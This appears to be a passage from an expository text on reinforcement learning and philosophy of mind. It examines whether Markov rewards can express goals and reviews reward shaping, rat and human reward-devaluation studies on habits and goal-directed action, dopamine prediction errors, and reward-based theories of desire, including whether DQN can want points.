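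The axiom compares gambles and doesn't mention utilities. Suppose γ = 1 and a traveller faces two gambles on a fair coin, involving an hour's wait at a station, a week in Rome and an afternoon at the dentist. In the first gamble, she waits and then goes to Rome if the coin lands heads, and goes straight to the dentist if it lands tails. In the second, she waits and then goes to the dentist on heads, and goes straight to Rome on tails. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between the two, because her chance of waiting is the same in both and it mustn't matter to her which event the wait delays. When γ is less than 1, the axiom compares gambles with unequal chances, so a delayed trip to Rome can be worth less to her.

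Alice breaks the axiom because she prefers a white kitchen after a blue hall and a blue kitchen after a white hall. Much more ordinary preferences break it too. Suppose one cup of coffee has a utility of 1 for someone, and two cups have a utility of 1.9. The reward for a cup is then 1, and the discount must be 0.9, because 1.9 = 1 + 0.9 × 1. Three cups must then have a utility of 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. If a third cup adds nothing for this person, no Markov reward describes what they want.

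The example also shows that the discount follows from the preferences. A designer who chooses γ to make learning easier may be changing the goal.

### A walk on the beach and a taxi's budget

The coffee drinker's preferences satisfy the first four axioms and break only the fifth, but other goals conflict with the axioms of expected utility theory. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues take up the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some things can be compared only in a specified respect. A stick isn't greater than a billiard ball, though it may be longer or heavier. Likewise, a walk on the beach and eating breakfast may have no common measure. A reward function still gives each a total, so either one total is higher or the two are exactly equal. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album neither prefers one to the other nor values them exactly equally,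 so any reward function that covers both objects misdescribes her preferences.

A limit on an expected value conflicts with independence. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that chooses left or right twice and must earn as much as it can while keeping the expected value of a second quantity at zero or above. As an illustration, suppose the agent is a taxi and the second quantity is the energy it saves relative to its budget. Left-left earns $40 but uses one unit too many, right-left earns $20 and also uses one unit too many, and right-right earns nothing but saves one unit.

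The taxi company is considering two plans. Plan A is to toss a coin between right-left and right-right, which earns $10 on average and exactly meets the energy budget. Plan B is to always go left-left, which earns $40 but exceeds the budget, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the taxi has to go right-right on half of all days, whatever the plan. Plan A now earns $5 on average and leaves energy unused. Plan B earns $20 on average and exactly meets the budget, so the company prefers B.

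This reversal violates independence, because the days spent going right-right are the same under both plans. But the reversal makes sense because the company's budget applies to the average. Whether the taxi can go left-left within budget depends on what it does on other days.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues that strict priorities are also hard to express with a reward function. A company might rank its taxis' policies by safety and consider speed only to break ties. If an accident has a reward of −1,000,000 and each minute saved has a reward of 1, the taxi should save a minute whenever doing so raises the chance of an accident by less than one in a million. A bigger penalty lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. In a single town with a limited number of policies, some penalty would be large enough to give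 the right ranking, but the company would have to know the town to choose it.

Vamplew and colleagues add that when a designer combines several objectives in a weighted sum, some reasonable compromises can never get the highest score. Say we rate routes from 0 to 10 for speed and for comfort. The motorway gets 10 and 0, the lane through the hills gets 0 and 10, and a third road gets 4 and 4. A passenger who wants neither rating to be too low will choose the third road. But if the weights add up to 1, one of them is at least a half, so either the motorway or the lane scores at least 5, and the third road scores only 4. A single number can still express the passenger's preference if we rate each whole trip by the lower of its two ratings, but it is difficult to divide that number among the steps of the trip.

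Some forms of risk aversion satisfy the axioms, but others do not. Someone who assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 0.7 to $1 and 1 to $2 prefers a certain $1 to a coin toss between $2 and nothing, and this preference satisfies the axioms. The usual choices in Allais's gambles violate them because they break independence. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of this kind that people's behaviour can differ from the goals they pursue. This is plausible when people make mistakes, but less so when someone sees the inconsistency and stands by both choices.

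Some designers make an agent cautious by subtracting a penalty for variance from its average earnings. A coin toss between $2 and nothing has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so if the penalty is four times the variance, the toss scores 1 − 4 = −3. Receiving nothing for certain scores 0. The agent would therefore turn down a free chance of winning $2. That choice also breaks independence, and few designers would mind if the axioms excluded a goal that leads to it.

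In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, the same kind of penalty leads to more sensible behaviour. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, and it scores 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, and it scores 1. But a policy that depends only on the present state can't do this, because it has no record of the first number.

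### Remembering the hall

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no single-number Markov reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Bowling and colleagues instead list the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. The difference depends partly on whether the designer may change the state description.

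If the painting robot has a sensor that shows the colour of the hall, the task has three states instead of two: the hall, the kitchen after a blue hall, and the kitchen after a white hall. Alice can give 1 for a white kitchen after a blue hall, 1 for a blue kitchen after a white hall, and 0 for everything else. This reward depends only on the latest step, and the robot earns 1 exactly when the rooms differ. Adding the missing information to the state also works for the agent that has to remember whether it received 0 or 1, and for the coffee drinker, whose state needs only a count of her cups.

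Sutton and Barto already require the state to include whatever in the past affects the future. The remedy extends this requirement to whatever in the past affects what the designer wants. *Rewarding Behaviors* explains why designers often overlook this. They can usually easily describe a robot's situation so that the effects of its actions depend only on the present state, but under the same description, natural rewards often depend on the past as well.

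The remedy can give the robot much more to learn. There are 1,024 ways to paint ten rooms in two colours, and the robot might have to treat each as a separate situation. For this reason, Abel and colleagues, in their paper on Alice's problem, doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. But a short summary of the history is often enough. If Alice only wants neighbouring rooms to differ, the robot needs to remember just the last colour.

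No amount of memory would let a reward function express the taxi company's goal, because the company's budget concerns an average over possible days, and the history of one day doesn't show what would have happened on the others. A longer memory also wouldn't give the egg's owner a preference for it. These two cases are therefore more serious exceptions to the reward hypothesis than the two-state task.

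### Alice's preferences and the robot's

Bowling and colleagues prove their theorem for two kinds of goals. For what they call subjective goals, the agent doing the maximising also holds the preferences, which rank histories of its own observations and actions. For what they call objective goals, a designer holds the preferences, which rank histories of what the designer observes. The designer may see more than the agent. For example, Alice can see both rooms from the garden, while the robot sees only the wall in front of it. She works out the rewards, including any discount, and the robot only has to add them up.

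When the goals are a designer's, the mathematics is nearly the same, but the reward expresses the designer's preferences. We can learn what Alice wants from her reward for differing rooms, but not whether the robot wants anything. This is the usual situation when people train machines, including when they use reward models, which developers fit to human judgements.

When the goals are the agent's own, the reward expresses the agent's preferences, but only because the theorem derives the reward from a ranking the agent already has. The theorem gives no reason to think that an agent trained on that reward would acquire the ranking.

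Abel and colleagues also separate the question of what a task is from the question of how Alice can express it to the learner, and they treat reward as an answer only to the second. Since they assume that the learner maximises its reward, their results show which of her wishes Alice could convey to a perfect reward maximiser. They leave the question of whether a real system becomes one to future work on learning.

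### What a reward of 7 means

If Alice gives the robot 7 for a white kitchen, we can't tell from the number alone how much she likes white kitchens. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. Syntax covers the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, and semantics covers their meaning. On this view, rewards are the simplest expressions, and we combine them into values by adding them up over time and averaging over possible outcomes. The meaning of the values is a ranking of policies.

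Two different reward functions can express the same ranking of policies. The simplest case is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. If Alice doubles all her rewards, 7 becomes 14 and no policy moves up or down. But adding the same number to every reward can change the ranking, as the maze showed.

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which they call reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that the extra reward must have a particular form if it is not to change which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

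γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with γ less than 1:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

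Abel and Ho illustrate this with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If that were the only extra reward, her best plan would be to run slowly one day and fast the next, collecting a reward every other day. She also needs a penalty for getting slower, which the subtracted potential provides.

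Two reward functions that express the same goal can still differ in usefulness. Someone who resolves to cook at home more will do much the same as someone who resolves to eat out less, but the first person can plan more easily because she can start with a single dish instead of thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Similarly, a shaped reward can help a robot learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take it a month.

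The comparison with language is helpful, but it doesn't tell us whose preference a reward expresses. The twitching robot's function U has a meaning in this sense, since it ranks the robot's actual jerks above all others, yet nobody prefers those jerks. A ranking of policies can be a designer's preference, an agent's or no one's, just as a sentence means the same thing whoever says it, even if no one does.

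Abel and Ho also give a practical reason for an agent to represent goals and not just policies. Suppose a rat has learned two routes to a large piece of cheese. One also collects a small blue piece off to one side, and the other collects a small pink piece off to the other side. If the rat averaged the two routes, it would walk straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. If it combined the two goals and then planned a route, it would get all three. So goals are useful to an agent that meets new combinations of tasks, although an agent whose task never changes could manage with a fixed route.

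### Other languages for goals

Alice can get what she wants without a sensor if she uses two rewards. One counts blue rooms and the other white rooms, and she accepts any policy that earns at least 1 of each. The all-blue house earns 2 and 0, the all-white house earns 0 and 2, and both mixed houses earn 1 and 1. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several rewards together can pick out any set of policies that prescribe a definite action in each state, apart from some degenerate sets. Bowling and colleagues point out that using this extra freedom means breaking at least one of their axioms. That is a problem only if the axioms are requirements of rationality, and the taxi company's budget suggests that independence sometimes isn't one.

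Vamplew and colleagues see another advantage in keeping rewards separate. An agent that learns how its actions affect speed and comfort individually can adapt almost at once when the passenger decides that comfort matters more, whereas an agent trained only on a single combined number would have to learn again.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Alice can use it to say that the robot should eventually have painted one room blue and the other white, or that it should always go left or always go right. Abel and Ho list temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards, and standard planning methods can still handle it. Programmers often turn such a formula into a reward machine, a small program that tracks how much of the task the agent has completed and gives rewards accordingly. Like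 the hall sensor, the reward machine adds information to the state. But a formula is only true or false of a given history, so the designer still has to decide how much to value a 90 per cent chance of fulfilling it.

Active inference, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, describes a goal as a probability distribution over observations. The agent acts to bring its observations close to this distribution. This works well for rock, paper, scissors, because the designer can specify a third for each move, which no Markov reward could make uniquely best. It works less well for the painting task. Suppose the target is a blue hall and white kitchen in half of all houses, and a white hall and blue kitchen in the other half. A robot that gives every house a blue hall and white kitchen misses this target, although Alice would be content with every house. When an engineer programs a robot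 to play each move a third of the time, the distribution expresses the engineer's preference for how the robot should play, although writers on active inference usually call the distribution the agent's preferences.

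## Rats and devalued food: acting from habit or for a goal

A rat can't tell us why it presses a lever, so psychologists have to find out by experiment. One way is to make the rat stop wanting the food that the lever delivers, then see whether it keeps pressing.

### A lever, two pellets and a bout of nausea

Two old theories make different predictions about what the rat will do. Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. On this theory, a rat that gets food after pressing becomes more likely to press when it next sees the lever, but the link contains no information about the food. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns what pressing leads to. As Drummond and Niv explain in a primer, Tolman's theory predicts that the rat will press less if it no longer wants the food, or if pressing no longer brings it.

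In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, two psychologists at Cambridge, published a test of this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the procedure:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of pellet, either sugar or grain. They also received pellets of the other type for free, whatever they did.
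2. The experimenters took the lever away.
3. They let each rat eat one of the two types and then made it feel sick, until it refused that type even when the pellets were free. For some rats this was the type they had worked for, and for others it was the free type.
4. They put the lever back and counted presses, but the lever no longer delivered anything.

Rats that had become averse to the pellet they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats that had become averse to the free pellet. Nausea alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Thorndike's link can't explain it either, because pressing had brought food to both groups equally often. The rats must have remembered which pellet came from the lever.

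The last step matters because a rat that received pellets during the test could press, get a pellet it now found disgusting, and become less likely to press again, which Thorndike's theory can explain. Without pellets, any difference between the groups has to come from what the rats already knew.

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine used results like these to define goal-directed action by two criteria. The animal must know that the act causes the outcome, and its behaviour must depend on how much it currently values the outcome. Perez and Dickinson call the first a belief and the second a desire, which makes the definition close to the Humean account of action that Smith defends. But the experimenters tested for the desire by removing it and then checking whether the behaviour changed, rather than attributing a desire to the rat after watching what it did. Nobody could run that test on the function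 U that rewards a robot for twitching.

### When the effect disappears

Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained for long enough kept pressing a lever for a pellet they would no longer eat. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, meaning that the situation triggers it whether or not the animal wants the result.

The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of practice. Several experimenters tried to show an effect of devaluation before 1981, and all failed. They had trained their rats on an interval schedule, in which food becomes available after a delay that varies around an average, and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food.

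Perez and Dickinson give a formula for each schedule. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y is the number of pellets per minute, then

ratio: Y = nB

interval: Y = B / (tB + a)

where n is the chance that a press pays, t is the average interval, and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. Take n = 0.1, t = 1 minute and a = 1. On the ratio schedule, a rat that doubles its rate from 20 presses a minute to 40 gets 4 pellets a minute instead of 2. On the interval schedule it gets 0.98 instead of 0.95, so it has little chance to notice that pressing makes any difference.

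In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on the two schedules so that a press was equally likely to bring food in both groups. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group. Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training works in a similar way. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. On this view, this weakens the rat's belief that pressing brings food, so pressing becomes a habit.

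This would explain why having a choice of levers keeps rats from forming habits. Kosaki and Dickinson trained some rats with two levers that delivered different foods, both on interval schedules, and these rats still responded to devaluation. Rats with only one lever did not. The same explanation may account for some exceptions to Adams's finding. In the 2022 study *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking their fill, although some became less sensitive to devaluation.

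### A stored value of 10

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains habits with reinforcement learning. It proposes that the brain has more than one system for making choices. A model-free system stores an estimate of how much reward each action has brought. A model-based system stores what each action leads to and uses this to calculate the action's value at the time of the choice.

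Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat and every press brings one. After each press, a model-free rat corrects its stored value for pressing:

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α [R − Q(press)]

With R = 10, the stored value climbs towards 10. A model-based rat gets the same number by multiplying:

chance that a press brings a pellet × value of a pellet = 1 × 10 = 10

Both rats press the lever. The experimenter then removes it and makes the pellets sickening, so their value falls to 0. The model-based rat now calculates 1 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press. The model-free rat's stored value is still 10, because only the results of further presses can change it.

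The same equation shows why the test has to be run without food. Suppose two model-free rats have α = 0.1, and one no longer wants the pellet the lever delivers, while the other no longer wants the free pellet. Without food, R = 0 for both, so one press lowers both stored values from 10 to 9, and the rats slow down equally. If the lever still delivered pellets, the first rat would get R = 0 and the second R = 10. After twenty presses, their stored values would be about 1.2 and 10. They would then behave as Tolman predicted, although neither had worked out what pressing leads to.

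Using stored values is faster and takes less computation than planning, but stored values adapt more slowly to change. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain. Early in training, a stored value is based on only a few presses, so planning is more accurate. After long practice, the stored value becomes reliable and the rat acts from habit.

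This fits Adams's result but doesn't easily explain the difference between the schedules. Perez and Dickinson object that in reinforcement learning accounts, goal-directed behaviour depends mainly on how likely an action is to bring a reward. That likelihood was the same for both groups of matched rats, yet only one group responded to devaluation.

The reward of 10 is the modeller's estimate of the rat's own preference for pellets, which we can check by offering the rat a free one. The stored value for pressing is a running average of past rewards, so it reflects what the rat preferred during training. After the illness, the rat leaves free pellets uneaten, but the stored value is still 10.

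### Acting for a reason

The two systems also differ in the kind of agency they allow. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that artificial learners act for reasons if they search forward through a model of their environment.

Both of our rats pass his test for minimal agency, since both press because they learned from reward. But only the model-based rat presses because it expects a pellet that it wants. The model-free rat would press just the same if it no longer wanted pellets, so getting a pellet isn't its reason for pressing now, even if pellets explain how it learned to press.

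This is a modest sense of "reason", since the lever experiments don't suggest that rats can reflect on their reasons, as Dung's fully intentional agents can. A real rat that presses the lever out of habit may still plan in other situations, so it could also meet the stricter definition in *Agency as a functional kind*, which requires a model of outcomes.

### Sweets, shocks and gold bars

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported evidence that practice turns people's actions into habits. Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips; 16 did this for one day and 15 for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

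de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce habits by practice, and all five failed. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. The students responded 74 per cent less to the signal for that wrist and only 2 per cent less to the other, and longer practice made no significant difference. An experiment with unpleasant noises and another with pictures of coins had similar results.

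The last two attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment without the scanner. In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900 times. In Amsterdam, the averages were about 11,400 and 2,100. In both cities, the two groups cut back about equally on pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of. The results were nearly four times as likely if the length of training had no effect on this reduction as if it had one.

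Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of training. In both studies, most volunteers hardly changed their behaviour after eating, even after only one day's practice. The teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that more practice has no further effect.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone full of corn chips may want to win some for later, or may press because they have nothing else to do. The researchers therefore trained 107 students to earn gold bars and diamonds worth money, then announced that one of the two would now cost them money. Most of the students adjusted clearly. Those who adjusted less included 24 of the 55 who had trained for one day but only 12 of the 52 who had trained for three, so practice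 seemed to make people more flexible.

In this experiment and in the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, people who still liked the devalued reward tended to change their behaviour less. The correlations were between 0.2 and 0.32, so liking explains only part of the differences between people. But someone who fails the test may still be pursuing a goal, because they may still like the reward.

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tested the other criterion, knowledge of what the act brings about. During training, a press had a 60 per cent chance of producing coins, and not pressing produced none. Then the researchers raised the chance of getting coins without pressing to 90 per cent, so people earned more by not pressing. In the first of three experiments, people had practised with one shape on the screen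 for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for 6. Their pressing fell from about 0.9 presses a second to under 0.4 with both shapes. Extra practice had no effect in the other two experiments either.

Practice does make people more likely to repeat an old response when they have to hurry. In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, one group practised matching four pictures to four keys about 4,000 times over four days, and another group about 40 times. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* reports that the well-practised group pressed the old keys more often when they had to answer quickly, but not when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

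Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) asked whether time pressure would also make people keep working for rewards they no longer wanted, in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* After 1,440 practice trials over six days, one group had to change some of their responses, and another had to hold back responses that led to a devalued reward. Time pressure revealed habits in the first group but not in the second. So practice can make a response come to mind quickly without making people pursue something they don't want.

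These failures don't show that people have no habits. The longest training in these experiments lasted days, while one diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form a habit. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues mention, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room.

The failures do cast doubt on the idea that habits are stored values, at least for people. de Wit and colleagues cite two studies that also measured how people made choices in a separate task. The more model-based someone's choices were, the better they adapted to devaluation. The studies found no link between how model-free someone's choices were and how well they adapted, although people with more model-free choices should have adapted less well if habits are stored values.

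### Does the habitual rat have a goal?

As long as the pellets are good, a rat that presses a lever out of habit behaves sensibly. When it is hungry, it presses and gets food without having to work out the consequences. If its current desire for pellets plays no part in the press, then an animal can act sensibly without representing its goal at the time.

This doesn't show that the rat could act sensibly if it had no goals at all. Suppose a woman drives the same way to work every day without thinking about the turns. One Saturday she sets out for the beach and turns towards the office. The turn is sensible on weekdays and silly on Saturday because she wants to go somewhere different, even though her wish didn't guide the turn on either day. Likewise, pressing is sensible for the rat only while it wants food. Sutton's claim that nothing is better or worse without a goal is consistent with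 this case, provided that the goal doesn't have to guide each act.

The rat may also still have food in mind. If Dickinson is right about long training, it may have lost track of the connection between the lever and the pellet. The experiment shows only that the rat's present attitude to the pellet doesn't control its pressing. Even a habit eventually fades, because each press without food lowers the stored value of pressing, whereas a frozen DQN can no longer learn and would keep pressing forever.

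The experiment more clearly supports a second conclusion, that a stored value is not a desire for the outcome. If the stored 10 were a desire for pellets, the rat would want pellets that it refuses to eat. The rat might want to press the lever for its own sake, as Smith could say that the woman simply wanted to tear at the photograph. But that would be a desire for pressing, not for food, and we would need evidence of it, like the scissors she might have fetched. If someone blocked the usual way to the lever, a rat that wanted to press it would look for another way, but a rat whose paw merely moves at the sight of the lever would not. Other theorists look for desire in a different part of the same learning system, the dopamine signal that may train the stored values.

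Someone who thinks agents need goals can still reply that past goals shaped these habits. The rat presses the lever rather than scratching at the wall because pressing brought food when it was hungry. In rats that passed the devaluation test early in training but would fail it later, a goal guided the pressing before it became a habit. Likewise, the woman once chose her route because she wanted to get to work.

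But Dickinson also found that rats on an interval schedule could be insensitive to devaluation after only limited training. We have no evidence that the pellet's value to these rats ever guided their pressing. Food may have strengthened the response from the start, as Thorndike supposed. Past rewards shaped their habit, but those rewards were past goals only if being rewarded by food already counts as having food as a goal.

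## Dopamine and the reward signal: is reward what an agent desires?

A stored value changes only when the learner gets a signal that its last estimate was too high or too low. In the brain, much of this signal seems to come from dopamine, a chemical that a small group of midbrain cells releases to many other regions. Some philosophers think the same system explains what it is to desire something.

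### A drop of juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes experiments in which monkeys learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, for a drop of fruit juice. Electrodes recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons. At first, most of these neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate when the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing had happened since then to mark the time.

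The temporal-difference error changes in the same way. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1 that comes one step after the light, and γ = 0.9. After training, the estimated value of the light is 1.

| Event | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | burst |
| Light, after training | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | no change |
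| No juice, after training | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | dip |

The neurons' firing therefore doesn't measure how much reward the monkey is getting. A trained monkey still gets its juice, but the neurons don't respond to it because it is fully expected. Like the rat's reward of 10 for a pellet, the reward of 1 for juice is the modeller's estimate of the animal's preference.

Even in 1997 the match was incomplete, since only 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons responded in these ways. They responded the same way to juice and to a piece of apple, but did not respond to a puff of air on the hand or to salt water in the mouth.

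*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how many laboratories have since repeated the finding. One later experiment tested whether the signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, it will learn nothing about a sound that later comes on with the light, because the food causes no prediction error. Psychologists call this blocking. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in a situation like this, the rats did learn about the second cue.

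Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simplest version of the theory predicts no error there. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to them. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes another dopamine signal unrelated to value.

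Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenge the standard theory most directly, in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn this, and mice that waited ten minutes needed about 9. Both groups therefore took roughly an hour and a half, and the first group's extra trials did not help it learn any sooner. The standard theory doesn't predict this, because it allows the step size α to take any value. Burke and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* keeps the standard theory and proposes a circuit that carries it out.

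The prediction-error theory still has good support for some dopamine pathways. But dopamine also responds to things an animal doesn't value, so a dopamine burst doesn't show that the animal got something it wanted.

### Radioman and the Weather Watchers

On the most common theory of desire, the motivational theory, desiring something means being disposed to bring it about. On a second theory, it means being disposed to feel pleasure when the thing happens. On evaluative theories, it means that the thing seems good to the agent.

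The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, known as Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and sees no point in it. He seems to want to turn on radios no more than the twitching robot wants to twitch, but the motivation theory implies that he desires to turn them on because he is disposed to do so.

Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, which can't move at all but feel hope when the sun shines and despair when clouds gather. They seem to want sunshine, although they have no disposition to bring it about. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* uses them to argue against the motivation theory of desire. It argues against the pleasure theory with a study of people addicted to heroin, who would press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but wouldn't do so for salt water.

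The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a reward theory of desire in 2004 and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, to desire something intrinsically, meaning for its own sake, is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. A reward here is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning, whether or not the person worked for it. In one of their examples, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, her smile was a reward, and he becomes more likely to step back at that point in future. He probably wants the smile as a sign of her approval, which he wants for its own sake.

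A sleeping mother still wants her children to be safe, so her desire can't be the learning signal, which lasts only a moment. Schroeder identifies desire with a lasting feature of how the brain is organised. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares this feature to a light bulb with a switch, which is still there when the light is off. Perceiving or thinking of the desired thing flips the switch, and the learning signal is the light.

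Arpaly and Schroeder accept that desires usually move us and that we usually enjoy getting what we want. They treat these as effects of desire, much as water is clear and drinkable because of what it is made of. People could recognise water by these properties before chemists discovered its composition. Likewise, Arpaly and Schroeder start from the typical effects of desire and look for whatever in the brain produces them.

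This lets the theory include desires that never lead us to act. Suppose a man wants his late father to have been proud of him. He can't do anything about it now, but if he finds a letter in which his father boasts about him, his brain may treat the news as a reward. A Weather Watcher can want sunshine in the same way.

A learning signal could still be useful to a creature that can't act, because rewards can train perception as well as action. Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated the brain areas that release dopamine. The hearing regions of the rats' brains reorganised and became better at processing that tone, unless the experimenters had blocked the dopamine receptors there. A Weather Watcher could similarly get better at noticing the first signs of a clearing sky.

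On this theory, Radioman has no desire to turn on radios if doing so triggers no learning signal. Pober describes a Radioman whose reward system does respond when he turns on a radio, though he still gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. The theory implies that this man wants to turn on radios. Anyone who thinks the original Radioman lacks a desire because the habit is pointless to him will probably think this one lacks it too.

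The morphine study supports the reward theory less than Tan suggests. It shows people working for something they don't enjoy, which is a problem for the pleasure theory. But the evidence that the dose was a reward is that people worked for it, and the motivation theory explains their work equally well.

### Could DQN want points?

The reward theory requires neither consciousness nor a body, so Tan concludes that a machine that learns from rewards can have desires. DQN, which plays Atari games, learns from the game score. On this theory, if DQN wants anything, it wants points, and the reward function expresses DQN's desire as well as the researchers' preference.

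This conclusion also assumes that DQN represents gaining points as a state of affairs, because in Schroeder's account the reward system responds to a representation of the thing desired. DQN's training program receives the score as a number, and it is not obvious that anything in the network represents gaining points in this way. Tan argues that learning systems of this kind can represent their rewards, relying on a theory in which a state's function determines what it represents.

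The theory also implies that DQN loses its desires when engineers freeze its weights, even though it plays exactly as before. Nothing that happens can train it any more, so nothing is a reward for it. If a drug stopped a woman's brain from learning for an afternoon, we would hardly conclude that she wanted nothing until the evening. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that the drug only disables her learning system for a while, whereas the engineers have removed DQN's. That is a fair reply, but it means that DQN's desire for points depended on the training program as much as on the network that plays the game.

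### Frog legs and a chocolate bar

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. The system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, and their theory ties desires to the reward received. Pober gives two examples in which this leads to strange results.

Marge is sure she will hate frog legs, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it sickly sweet. Marge's brain treated the frog legs as a reward, and Homer's didn't treat the chocolate as one. So the theory seems to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want his Milky Way.

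Arpaly and Schroeder can say that Marge wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. They can also say that Homer wanted a taste he remembered and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober accepts that this is possible but finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge acquired a new desire at dinner.

Pober argues mainly from timing. A desire causes us to go and get something, so it has to be active before we have that thing. Received reward comes too late, but expected reward rises as soon as the monkey sees the light that signals juice. Pober therefore identifies a desire for juice with the reward system's standing tendency to respond to signs that juice is coming.

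In reinforcement learning terms, the original theory ties desires to the reward function, while Pober's ties them to the value function. If Pober is right, knowing an agent's whole reward function isn't enough to know what the agent wants now, because that depends on what it has learned to expect.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered treating expectations as desires and rejected the idea, because an expectation is a prediction, which can be true or false, and a desire can't be either. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content. Someone can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, or want it to be. The difference is in how she should respond if the morning is grey. She should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it to satisfy the desire. So a state with the content of a prediction could still work as a desire.

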